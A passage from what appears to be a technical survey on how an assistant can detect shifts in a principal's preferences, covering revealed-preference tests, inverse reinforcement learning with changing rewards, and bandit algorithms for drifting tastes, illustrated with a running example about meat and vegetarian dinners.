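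An assistant that buys for a household faces a further problem, because a basket may reflect two people's preferences. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tested the hypothesis that people in couples have the same mix of preferences as single people, and rejected it in Dutch, Russian and Spanish spending data. The test doesn't compare the same people before and after they enter a relationship, so it is better evidence that the two groups differ than that moving in together changes a person's tastes.

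### Dating a change of utility

A violation of GARP doesn't show when preferences changed. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, extended Afriat's inequalities to estimate the date. They assume that utility has this form:

- before time τ: v(x)
- from time τ on: v(x) + α · x

The base utility v is unknown except that it is increasing and concave, so each further unit of a good adds less utility. The date τ of the change is also unknown, as is α, the extra utility that each unit of a good gives after the change. Since α can't be negative, the model represents a loss of taste for meat as a gain in taste for the vegetarian dish.

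The new inequalities follow from how someone spends a budget well. She buys more of a good until the last unit adds λ_t times its price in utility. After the change, α supplies part of that amount, so the base utility has to supply only λ_t × p_t − α. With v_t for the base utility of the basket in period t, the record fits a change at τ if some set of numbers satisfies the following for all s:

1. v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t), for every t before τ
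2. v_s ≤ v_t + (λ_t p_t − α) · (x_s − x_t), for every t from τ on
3. α_i ≤ λ_t p_t,i, for every good i and every t from τ on

The third condition ensures that more of a good never lowers the base utility. Several dates may satisfy all three conditions, and then the record doesn't determine when the change happened.

After the change, the principal buys as if good i were discounted by α_i/λ_t. For the two weeks of dinners, suppose that only her taste for the vegetarian dish changed. Its real price in the later week is 2. The inequalities hold only if she acts as if it cost less than 1, because at a price of exactly 1 both baskets would cost 6 and she could still afford the first. So her new liking for a vegetarian dinner must be worth more than 1 in money to her. An assistant therefore learns a minimum size for the change as well as whether one occurred.

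Because real data contain errors, the inequalities may not hold exactly for any date. For each candidate date, a linear program finds the smallest number Φ that makes all the inequalities hold when added to the right-hand side of the first two. The estimated change point is the date with the smallest Φ, because at the true date Φ only has to make up for noise. A further test checks whether Φ at the estimated date is larger than noise would plausibly produce. If so, a single change of this form doesn't explain the record either.

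Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared their method with CUSUM in 1,000 simulations with two goods and a change at the 26th observation. They judged the two methods' performance comparable, even though CUSUM was given the exact utility functions from before and after the change and their method wasn't. This is encouraging for an assistant, which never knows its principal's utility function, but the published comparison covers only one choice of utilities and noise. The noise was measurement error in the quantities, with a known spread, and a careless principal's choices may not vary in that way. The method also analyzes a complete record after the fact, so the comparison doesn't show how soon it would detect a change as observations arrive.

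They also applied the method to trading in two wireless technologies, WiFi and WiMAX, in the Yahoo! Buzz Game, a fantasy stock market from 2005 in which players traded shares in competing technologies. In the inequalities, they used the number of Yahoo searches for each technology in place of its price, and its average daily share price in place of the quantity bought. The data for April 1 to 17 fit a single utility function, but those for the whole period from April 1 to 29 do not. The method placed the change at April 18, which coincides with Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip. The smallest α that explains the data is 0 for WiFi and 5.9 for WiMAX.

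This looks like a change of information more than a change of taste. The players presumably wanted to do well in the game both before and after the announcement, and the news gave them a reason to expect more of WiMAX. A derived preference changed and the basic one did not, as when the principal reads a report about the farm. Aprem and Krishnamurthy describe the cause as a change in the "ground truth" that affects utility, so they don't claim otherwise. The example also differs from one person's shopping, since it treats a whole market as a single chooser and treats search counts as prices. It supports the method's ability to date a change, but it covers only one event.

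### Dividing a fall in consumption between prices and tastes

Economists have studied the assistant's meat problem in whole countries. In the 1980s, many people in the meat industry believed that health concerns had turned consumers away from red meat. Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, tested this belief using GARP-style conditions. In Australian data covering 72 quarters and five kinds of meat, they found only two pairs of baskets that violated the conditions, and the baskets in each pair cost almost exactly the same. They found no violations in American data from 1947 to 1983. Chicken had become cheaper and beef more expensive in both countries, and they concluded that prices and total spending could account for the whole shift.

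The word "could" weakens that conclusion. A violation requires that each of two baskets was affordable when the consumer bought the other. When spending grows over the years, people can usually still afford their old baskets, but they usually couldn't have afforded the new ones earlier. In the longer American series, the later basket was affordable at the earlier date in only 73 pairs of years, while the reverse held in 581. The Australian data allowed many more comparisons, and Chalfant and Alston still found no significant violations after adjusting purchases for the growth in spending, so their result is some evidence of stable preferences. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) mentions a useful check for such cases: finding the smallest change in budgets that would produce a violation. If that change is large, the absence of violations is only weak evidence that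 preferences were stable.

A more basic obstacle is that the test can't detect a change of taste if price changes could have caused the same shift in purchases. Alston and Chalfant (1992) point out in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP* that with only two goods, a violation seems to require people to buy more of the good that became more expensive and less of the one that became cheaper. The principal did this in the example with six dinners. If she had lost her taste for meat while its price was rising, her record would satisfy GARP however far her meat orders fell.

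Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, therefore measured the smallest change of taste that would explain the data. They studied smoking in Britain from 1980 to 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other everyday goods. They used household surveys from every second year and looked at people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by whether they were light, moderate or heavy smokers. Their model resembles the one above, except that only the taste for tobacco can change, it can change in every period, and it can fall as well as rise. A loss of taste then works like an extra tax, because people buy as if tobacco cost more than it does. Among the taste changes that satisfy the inequalities, the method picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

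They found that the price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. The shift away from tobacco was larger among the better educated, but the difference was statistically significant only for light and moderate smokers. In several years, the tastes of less educated heavy smokers did not differ significantly from their tastes in 1980.

Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount of tobacco differs in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone can explain any record. The model's fit is therefore no evidence that tastes changed, and only the size of the required change is informative. The paper also fits one base utility to all six groups, so the taste term includes lasting differences between groups as well as changes over time. This probably matters a good deal, because the model has only two goods, tobacco and everything else, and a fall in smoking while the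 relative price of tobacco rises can't violate GARP on its own. The need for a taste change must come from the differences between groups, or from periods in which people did not cut back as the price rose.

"Taste" in this study also covers everything else that affects people's choices apart from prices and budgets, including beliefs. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the better educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Adams and colleagues think this suggests a link between information and taste, but they did not test it. By the same method, a principal who eats less meat on her doctor's advice would appear to have changed her taste.

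The part attributed to prices can be wrong as well. Rees-Jones and Rozema found in *Price Isn't Everything* that when American states raise cigarette taxes, there are also increases at about the same time in spending on anti-smoking programs, media coverage, lobbying and restrictions on where people may smoke. Someone who quits that year may be responding to any of these. An assistant can make the same mistake with meat prices, since an outbreak of disease on farms makes meat more expensive and may also put the principal off eating it.

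## Inverse reinforcement learning with a reward that changes over time

Revealed-preference tests treat each basket as a separate decision, but many of the actions an assistant observes are steps toward a later goal. A principal who walks to the butcher on Saturday may not enjoy the walk, but it lets her cook meat on Sunday. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from whole sequences of such steps. Most IRL methods assume that this function stays the same. The methods that let it change come largely from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know what mice seek when they aren't given a task.

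### Maximum-entropy IRL

IRL describes behavior in terms of states, such as what is in the fridge, and actions, such as going to the butcher. It also needs to know, or estimate, how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The standard version, maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, extends the logistic choice model from single choices to sequences:

P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

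Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Q is the long-run value of an action, including what the action makes possible later. The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum in the first formula. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Beta no longer appears because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling beta.

To fit a reward, the algorithm repeats three steps:

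1. Start from a guess at the reward of every state.
2. Compute Q, and from it the probability of every action in every state.
3. Adjust the rewards so that the actions the person actually took become more probable.

Fitting a single reward goes wrong if the person pursued two different things. Suppose the assistant fits one reward to equal numbers of evenings from before and after the fall in the meat share. It will predict meat on 65% of evenings, which describes neither period. The result can be worse with sequences of actions, because steps toward one goal are often steps away from the other. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, discuss a version of IRL that assumes every observed action was the best one available. If the goals conflict, this version is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They recommend cutting the record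 where the goal changed and fitting a reward to each piece. In their example, a simulated snake chases food that keeps moving, and they gave the algorithm the times of the moves. An assistant could get such dates from a change-point test, but any error in the dates would carry over to the rewards.

### Why several rewards fit the same behavior

Even when the reward stays the same, behavior doesn't determine it. Suppose the principal goes to the butcher on 80% of Saturdays and to the vegetable market on the rest, and always cooks on Sunday what she bought. If Sunday's reward counts as much as Saturday's, the butcher must be worth 1.39 more to her in total than the market. All of that may come from the meat, or all of it from a chat with the butcher. The chat may even be worth 5 to her and the meat −3.61. Her choices fit all three cases equally well. The difference matters when the assistant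 considers ordering meat by mail, which would suit her in the first case but take away the part she likes in the second.

If the reward may also differ from week to week, the fit can attribute her behavior to the meat one week and the chat the next. The fitted reward then changes even though she does the same thing every Saturday.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, build on a formula that describes all the rewards consistent with a given pattern of behavior:

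r_t(s, a) = ln P_t(a in s) + ν_t(s) − γ × (expected ν_{t+1} of the next state)

Here the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, and ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t. For any choice of these values that is zero at the end of the task, the formula gives a reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. With 25 states and 50 time steps, that leaves 1,250 free numbers. If the task never ends and the reward never changes, the corresponding formula leaves only 25.

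A constant reward can also produce changing behavior. A principal who leaves for vacation on Friday stops filling the fridge on Wednesday, because food bought then would spoil. Her reward function is the same as on Monday, and a model that includes the departure date predicts the change in her behavior.

IRL shares part of this ambiguity with the revealed-preference tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) notes that any increasing transformation of a utility function predicts the same best choices, so a single estimate isn't useful and the observer should work with the whole set of utility functions that fit the choices. Maximum-entropy IRL does determine the scale, because it infers the strength of a preference from how often the person acts against it. That helps only if the logistic model describes her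 mistakes accurately. If she becomes more careless while her preferences stay the same, all her fitted rewards shrink toward each other.

An algorithm therefore has to restrict how the reward may change before it can say anything about whether it did.

### Slow drift between goals

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the reward is a mixture of a few fixed "goal maps" and that only the mixture changes. A goal map gives every state a reward. For the principal, one map might reward states with a good steak and another might reward states with a quick dinner. At time t the reward is

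r_t(s) = α_{1,t} × u_1(s) + … + α_{K,t} × u_K(s)

where u_k is a goal map and α_{k,t} its current weight. Each weight follows a random walk: it equals the previous weight plus a normally distributed step with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A small σ makes large steps improbable, so the weights drift. With 25 states, 50 time steps and two maps, the method estimates 150 numbers instead of 1,250.

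The algorithm, dynamic IRL, starts from random values and alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed, penalizing abrupt changes in the weights. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps and σ by how well the fitted model predicted held-out trajectories.

Ashwood and colleagues applied dynamic IRL to an experiment that most later papers also use. Ten thirsty mice and ten that weren't thirsty moved freely through a dark maze with 127 nodes for seven hours. For the thirsty mice, one dead end had a water port, which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. From 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL recovered one map that rewards the water port and one that rewards the entrance, or "home". The water port was more rewarding at the start of a trip, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the mice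 that weren't thirsty, the method found a home map and an "explore" map with rewards spread through the maze. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

The method needs more than a hundred trajectories, and they must follow a similar course in time because they all share one set of weights. A mouse makes a hundred trips to the water port in a night, but a principal stops eating meat only once. The assistant could instead give each week its own set of weights and treat that week's seven dinners as seven short trajectories, but seven dinners are not much data for estimating the weights.

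The smooth curves also don't show that individual mice switch gradually from water to home. The average over 200 trips would change gradually even if every mouse switched abruptly, each at a different time.

### Switching between a few rewards

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume abrupt switches instead. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes a small number of separate reward functions, which they call intentions. At every step exactly one is active. A Markov chain governs the switches, meaning that the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

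1. Given the current rewards and switching probabilities, compute how probable each intention is at each moment, using the whole trajectory.
2. Re-estimate the switching probabilities, and fit each reward again to the moments that probably belong to it.

The method is useful for an assistant because it keeps old intentions available. It can store one reward for the principal's winter stews and another for her summer salads, and it doesn't have to relearn either. But the number of intentions is fixed in advance, so a new taste has no reward of its own until someone refits the model with an additional intention.

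Zhu and colleagues compared their switching method with dynamic IRL in a simulated grid of 25 cells. An agent walks toward a destination, and each time it hits a barrier it has a 30% chance of changing its goal. Across 1,024 trajectories, the switching method predicted held-out behavior better and almost exactly tracked the probability that the agent had given up. Dynamic IRL overestimated that probability early and underestimated it later. Raising σ from 0.01 to 10, which should allow more abrupt changes, made little difference. The switching method also outperformed dynamic IRL on both the thirsty mice and the others. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a step function probably describes changes of intention better than a smooth one.

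I would put limited weight on that conclusion.

The simulated agent switched abruptly by design. The switching method also predicted better than dynamic IRL when both used a single reward, so part of its lead comes from a better way of fitting rewards, not from modeling change as steps rather than drift. Dynamic IRL with a well-chosen σ recovered the policy for reaching the destination more accurately than the switching method did, though it did badly on the policy for giving up.

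A further experiment shows that an intention can be very different from a preference. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers moved the water to the other spout whenever a mouse had learned where it was. Zhu and colleagues found three intentions. In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In the second, it chose more or less at random after an error, and in the third, it tried the opposite spout regardless of the result. The mice presumably wanted water throughout, but their strategy changed, and perhaps also their attention or their beliefs about the spouts.

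### Switches that depend on the past

In a Markov chain, the next intention depends only on the current one, which can lead the model to infer switches that never happened. Suppose the principal likes variety and wants whatever she didn't eat yesterday. If the model's rewards don't depend on yesterday's dinner, it may infer two tastes that alternate every night.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of memory. The probability of a switch can depend on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on its previous location as well as its current one. In the maze, the full model divided a mouse's path into long stretches of seeking water, going home and exploring. Versions without one or both kinds of memory produced many rapid switches, including "water" stretches in which the mouse never reached the water.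 In the full model, an exploring mouse that is already at the port gets more reward from leaving than from staying, as one would expect when the port stays dry for 90 seconds.

Giving the reward a longer memory doesn't always improve predictions. In a second dataset, of mice wandering through an empty arena, rewards that depended on the previous state predicted held-out behavior worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this is because they merged repeated actions when preparing the data, which obscured how much time had passed. Memory also requires more computation, because the model treats every combination of recent states as a new state. The maze has 127 locations, so remembering just two gives 127², or 16,129, combinations.

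*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which avoids this by using a small recurrent neural network to compress the history into a running summary. At each step the network outputs a weight for every intention. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that intention, and rescales the results to add up to one. It then fits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it, retrains the network on the same probabilities, and repeats.

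They tested PRISM on a "frustration gridworld", where the agent's chance of giving up grows by 15 percentage points with each barrier it hits, up to 90%, and starts again from zero after a switch. A principal who abandons vegetarian cooking after the fourth failed recipe would behave in a similar way. PRISM predicted held-out trajectories best, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. The table below gives the error of the recovered policies, measured by how far their value under the true reward is from that of the true policy:

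| Method | Error, reaching the goal | Error, giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Same reward-fitting method, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single reward did best on reaching the goal and worst on giving up, so it had mostly learned the more common behavior. An assistant that models its principal with a single reward would probably fail in the same way, because its model would remain good for her old preferences but be poor for her new ones.

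On the thirsty mice, PRISM reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model by Ke and colleagues. If these are averages per step, PRISM assigned a typical probability of 52% to a mouse's next move, compared with 48% for the other model. This comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because its network receives the action taken at each step as an input, and that input may include the move the model is scored on predicting.

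PRISM is also the only one of these methods that its developers tested on human behavior, using recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, it separated the phases of a task: approaching an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling. Nobody in the recordings changed their mind about what they wanted, and none of the papers tests whether its method can detect a lasting shift in one person's preferences.

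PRISM would also be hard for an assistant to use in practice, because it needs the complete record before it starts. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could run as the data arrive. It predicted about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

### As few switches as possible

Shehab and colleagues don't fix the number of rewards or assume anything about how the switches come about. They look for the reward sequence that explains the behavior with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record:

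1. Find the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain.
2. Record a switch where that stretch begins.
3. Do the same for what remains, until the whole record is covered.

This method provably gives the smallest possible number of switches, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state at every moment. With real data, the observer has to estimate these probabilities, and can miss a change in reward that is small enough to fall within the margin of error. The following results are averages over ten simulated rewards with five switches each, in a grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps. Agreement is 1 if the recovered periods match the true ones and about 0 for random guesses.

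| Trajectories observed | Switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

Even 200,000 trajectories give only about 8,000 visits to each cell at each time step, if the visits are evenly spread. At the very strict confidence level that Shehab and colleagues used, each probability is still uncertain by around 14% when the five actions are about equally likely. The simulated changes were small, at most 0.1 to 0.4 per reward, whereas the fall in the principal's meat share corresponds to a change of 1.39. Detecting a shift of that size would take far less data, but still more repetitions of the same situation than one person's life provides. With little data, the algorithm errs on the side of caution, missing real switches rather than reporting false ones, so an assistant that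 used it would tend to keep its old estimate for too long.

The same paper offers a second restriction, which is to use the fewest goal maps that can explain the behavior and let their weights change in any way. Shehab and colleagues used it to learn rewards in an open grid, then predicted behavior in grids with added walls or sticky cells. With walls, the average log-likelihood was −1.252, almost as good as the true reward's −1.250, compared with −1.324 for a fixed reward and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. The main reason to infer rewards is to predict behavior when circumstances change. A share of 80% describes only the evenings the assistant observed, while a correct reward also predicts what the principal will do if the butcher closes or the price of meat doubles.

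### Tracking with a constant step

An assistant can also skip the question of when the reward changed and simply keep its estimate up to date. For the meat share, the update after each dinner is

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (tonight's choice − old estimate)

where the choice is 1 for meat and 0 for vegetarian. If the step size μ is 1 divided by the number of dinners so far, the estimate is the ordinary average, and it becomes ever harder to move. That is why 30 evenings at 50% after 300 at 80% only bring the pooled share down to 77%. With a constant μ of 0.05, the estimate would be down to about 56% on average. The price is permanent noise. Even if nothing ever changes, an estimate with this step size typically strays about six percentage points from the true share.

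*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses a constant step size to estimate a whole reward function. Its algorithm uses the steps that other learners take to improve their decisions, each of which gives a rough estimate of the reward's slope at that point. The algorithm moves a test point along these slopes and adds random noise. In the long run, the test point visits each location with a frequency proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is a constant set by the step sizes, so the observer can infer the reward from these frequencies.

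They then let the reward jump at random among several versions and prove what happens in three cases:

- If the jumps are much rarer than the updates, the algorithm behaves as if the reward were constant.
- If jumps and updates happen at about the same rate, the estimate follows a process that itself switches between rewards.
- If the jumps are much faster than the updates, the algorithm learns the average of the rewards, weighted by how often each one applies.

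The last case can mislead an assistant. If the principal's vegetarian friend comes to dinner every other evening, a slow tracker settles near 50%, which is wrong both for evenings with the friend and for evenings alone. Tracking also doesn't flag shifts, so to detect one, the assistant has to store old estimates and compare them with the current one. The theory covers cases where the learning steps are observed, but a person's dinner choices don't reveal those steps.

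### From a fitted reward to a detection

When a model allows the reward to change over time, the fitted reward almost always changes somewhat, so the fitted path alone is no evidence of a shift. The assistant has to compare this model with one in which the reward stays constant. The more flexible model fits its training data better even when the true reward didn't change, and there are two common ways to correct for this.

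One option is to score both models on data that was not used to fit either, as the mouse studies do. This is hard with a single principal. If the assistant holds out every fifth of the same 330 evenings, only six of the held-out dinners come from after the change. Even if the assistant knew both shares exactly, the model with a change would beat the constant one by only about 1.2 units of log-likelihood on average, and chance moves that figure by about 1.6 in either direction. Repeating the procedure so that each evening is held out once makes better use of the record.

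The other way is to charge for every additional number in the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (fitted numbers) × ln(observations) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

A lower BIC is better. For the 330 evenings, a constant share has a BIC of 359.5, and a model with an old share, a new share and a date for the change has a slightly lower one, 359.2. Ten evenings earlier, with only 20 dinners after the change, the constant share would still have had the lower BIC, 342.0 against 345.3. The assistant therefore needs about a month of changed behavior to detect the change, much like CUSUM. Each further switch adds another share and another date, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 5.8 to lower the BIC.

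Neither correction settles how many rewards there are. Zhu and colleagues used BIC to choose two intentions for the thirsty mice, while Ke and colleagues found that three best fit longer stretches of the same recordings. PRISM's held-out score kept improving up to six, the largest number tried, but Sheng and colleagues chose three, partly because they could name them. With the robot arm, five or more intentions split the movements into fragments too short to interpret. An assistant that keeps adding rewards as long as the score improves may infer that its principal's preferences change several times a week.

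Refitting the model can also change the inferred reward when the principal's preferences haven't changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* notes that most IRL methods search for a local optimum, so the result may depend on where the search starts. If the assistant refits its model every Sunday, it should run each fit from several starting points before treating a new reward as evidence of a new preference.

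A switch between intentions doesn't by itself show a lasting change in preferences. The mice wanted water again on the next trip, just as a principal who has eaten wants dinner again tomorrow. In a switching model, a lasting shift would appear as a new intention taking over and the old one not returning, or returning much less often. The assistant can only detect this after waiting longer than the usual gap between the old intention's appearances.

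### How the prior turns a slow change into a jump

In the logistic model, the steady 30-week decline from 80% to 50% that CUSUM was slow to detect corresponds to a drop in the principal's preference for meat from 1.39 to zero. Dynamic IRL and a switching model will describe this record differently because they penalize change differently.

Under a random walk, the penalty for a step grows with the square of its size. With σ = 0.1 per week, a fall of 1.39 in a single week lowers the log-likelihood by 1.39² / (2 × 0.1²), or about 97 units. The same fall spread over thirty equal weekly steps lowers it by only about 3 in total. A switching model applies about the same penalty to each change, whatever its size. At an average rate of one change a year, the penalty is about ln 52, or 4 units, for a single jump and about 120 for thirty small steps.

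The data can do little to settle such differences. Over the 210 evenings of the decline, the best-fitting single jump is from about 72.5% to 57.5%. The true gradual fall has a log-likelihood only about 0.9 higher on average, which amounts to odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of drift. An assistant that uses dynamic IRL will report a slow drift, and one that allows a single switch will report a jump around week 15, mostly because of what each assumed.

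Researchers haven't settled which assumption suits animals better. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue that natural behavior changes continuously and that cutting it into segments creates artificial boundaries. Their model describes behavior as a blend of reusable components whose weights can change smoothly, so a mouse can be partly grooming and partly turning. Three of these researchers also worked on the switching model by Ke and colleagues. The better assumption may depend more on the timescale and the research question than on the animal.

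An assistant that uses the wrong model may misidentify the cause of a change. If the principal watches a documentary and eats differently from the next day, a random walk with σ = 0.1 spreads the fall in the fitted preference over the weeks before and after. With seven dinners a week, almost a fifth of the fall appears two months before the documentary, so the assistant may blame something that happened then. A switching model makes the opposite mistake by assigning a precise date to a slow decline. If the assistant fits both kinds of model and they give different dates, it should treat the date as unknown.

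## Bandits that track drifting preferences

So far, both dishes have been on the menu every evening, and each dinner has given the assistant evidence about both. Many assistants instead choose what to offer and see only the reaction to that choice. In machine learning this is called a bandit problem, after slot machines, because a gambler who repeatedly picks one of several machines sees only what that machine pays.

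Suppose the assistant now proposes one dish each evening, and the principal either accepts it or cooks something herself. She accepts the meat dish 50% of the time when it is proposed and the vegetarian dish 20% of the time. These rates fit the earlier example, because in the logistic model a principal with these rates picks meat 80% of the time when offered both dishes. Then she comes to like the vegetarian dish as much as the meat, so she would accept it 50% of the time too.

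A CUSUM needs about 31 vegetarian offers to detect this rise. If the assistant proposes the vegetarian dish one evening in ten, that takes about 310 days. If it has stopped proposing the dish, it will never detect the change, because she still accepts meat as often as before. It would detect a loss of interest in meat much sooner, because it offers meat most evenings. If her acceptance of meat fell from 50% to 20%, the alarm would come after about 36 meat offers, or 40 evenings.

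### What testing costs

Researchers usually judge bandit algorithms by dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option at that moment. While the principal accepts meat on 50% of evenings when offered and the vegetarian dish on 20%, each vegetarian offer adds 0.3 to the regret. A total of 30 means she accepted, on average, 30 fewer dinners than if the assistant had always offered her current favorite.

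Suppose her acceptance of the vegetarian dish jumps from 20% to 80% at some point in 1,000 evenings. A CUSUM designed for this jump needs about 8.3 offers to detect it. If the assistant offers the apparently worse dish on a share α of evenings, it loses about 0.3 × 1,000α dinners to these tests and about 0.3 × 8.3/α to the delay in detecting the jump. The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, at α = √(8.3/1,000), or about one evening in eleven, and is then about 55 dinners. An assistant that never tests loses 150 dinners if the jump comes halfway through. Over four times as many evenings, the best test rate halves and the total loss doubles, so the loss grows with the square root of the time.

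Standard bandit algorithms, which assume that preferences never change, test less than this. The best known, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each dish's average acceptance and offers the dish with the highest total. If preferences stay fixed, the number of times it offers a worse dish grows only with the logarithm of the number of evenings, T. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that if an algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, then in some cases where an option improves for a while, its regret is at least of order T/ln T, which is almost proportional to T. No algorithm can keep its regret below order √T in both situations.

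### Sliding windows and discounting

One remedy is to forget old evidence. Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ evenings:

1. Offer every dish once.
2. For each dish, compute the share of its offers in the last τ evenings that she accepted.
3. Add a bonus of √(ξ × ln τ / n), where n is the number of times the assistant offered the dish in those τ evenings and ξ is a constant.
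4. Offer the dish with the highest total.

As old offers of the neglected dish drop out of the window, n falls and the bonus rises until the assistant offers it again. With a window of 100 evenings and ξ = 1/2, the value used in the paper's simulations, the assistant would offer the vegetarian dish about 11 times per 100 evenings while she accepts it 20% of the time. With a window of 1,000 evenings, it would offer the dish only about 27 times per 1,000.

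Discounted UCB, an older method, multiplies the weight of all past evidence by a factor slightly below 1 each evening, so old evidence fades gradually instead of being dropped at a sharp cut-off.

A short window leaves few observations per dish, so the estimates are noisy and the assistant must test often. A long window keeps outdated evidence in use after a change. The bound on the number of evenings with the wrong dish shows both effects. Apart from a small remainder, it is

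C × T × ln τ / τ + τ × (number of changes)

where C is larger when the dishes are closer together in appeal. The first term falls as the window gets longer and the second one rises. Garivier and Moulines suggest τ = 2√(T ln T / number of changes), which is 166 evenings for one change in 1,000 evenings and 83 for four. The regret is then of order √(number of changes × T × ln T).

This formula requires knowing the number of changes in advance, which an assistant doesn't. And if changes keep coming at a steady rate, as they probably do over a principal's life, the best window stops growing with T, and the assistant keeps choosing the wrong dinner a fixed share of the time, no matter how long it works for the principal.

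In one simulation, an option's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 50%. Ordinary UCB reacted very quickly to the rise because its estimate for that option was still quite uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to switch back because its average included about 2,000 rounds of good results. Both forgetting methods adapted much faster, with little difference between them. They also tracked the best option in a second simulation, where it changed back and forth in smooth cycles, so they may suit seasonal tastes too.

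### Restarts under a budget for change

Preferences may also drift constantly, leaving no meaningful number of changes to count. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits only the total change, and calls this limit the variation budget V. The total is the sum, over the whole period, of each evening's largest change in any dish's acceptance rate. A rise from 20% to 80% adds 0.6 to this total, whether it happens overnight or over a year.

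Their algorithm, Rexp3, starts afresh at regular intervals. With K for the number of dishes, it works as follows:

1. Divide the T evenings into batches of length (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3).
2. At the start of each batch, give every dish a weight of 1.
3. Each evening, draw a dish at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small minimum probability for every dish.
4. If she accepts, raise the weight of that dish. The smaller its probability was, the larger the increase.
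5. At the end of the batch, discard all weights.

With two dishes, 1,000 evenings and a budget of 0.6, each batch lasts 157 evenings. For K dishes, T evenings and a budget of V, the regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). No algorithm can guarantee less, apart from a factor that depends only on the logarithm of K.

The power of 2/3 comes from a worst case with many small changes. Suppose her favorite changes at random every Δ evenings, and she prefers it to the rest by only about 1/√Δ. The assistant can't recognize so small a margin within Δ evenings, so it loses about √Δ in each period and T/√Δ overall. Shorter periods would increase the total loss, but the T/Δ changes of size 1/√Δ must fit within the budget V, so Δ is at least (T/V)^(2/3). The worst-case total loss is therefore about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A person's tastes are unlikely to change this way, so the bound is probably too pessimistic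 for a slow drift in one direction.

Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that versions of UCB with periodic resets, sliding windows or discounting all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

### Forced exploration and explicit detection

Forgetting on a schedule throws away good evidence when nothing has changed. The assistant can instead restart only when a change-point test raises an alarm, but the test needs data on dishes that the assistant would otherwise avoid. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine a standard bandit algorithm with a detector:

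1. At regular intervals, offer every dish once, however unpromising it looks. This is forced exploration.
2. On all other evenings, offer what the bandit algorithm picks.
3. Pass every reaction to a detector for that dish, such as a GLR test.
4. When any detector raises an alarm, discard the evidence on all dishes and restart, with somewhat more frequent tests than before.

Because the test rate rises with each alarm, the procedure doesn't need the number of changes in advance. The detector needs on the order of ln T offers to detect a change. Ordinary UCB offers a worse dish only about that many times over T evenings, so without forced exploration, detecting a change could take all T evenings.

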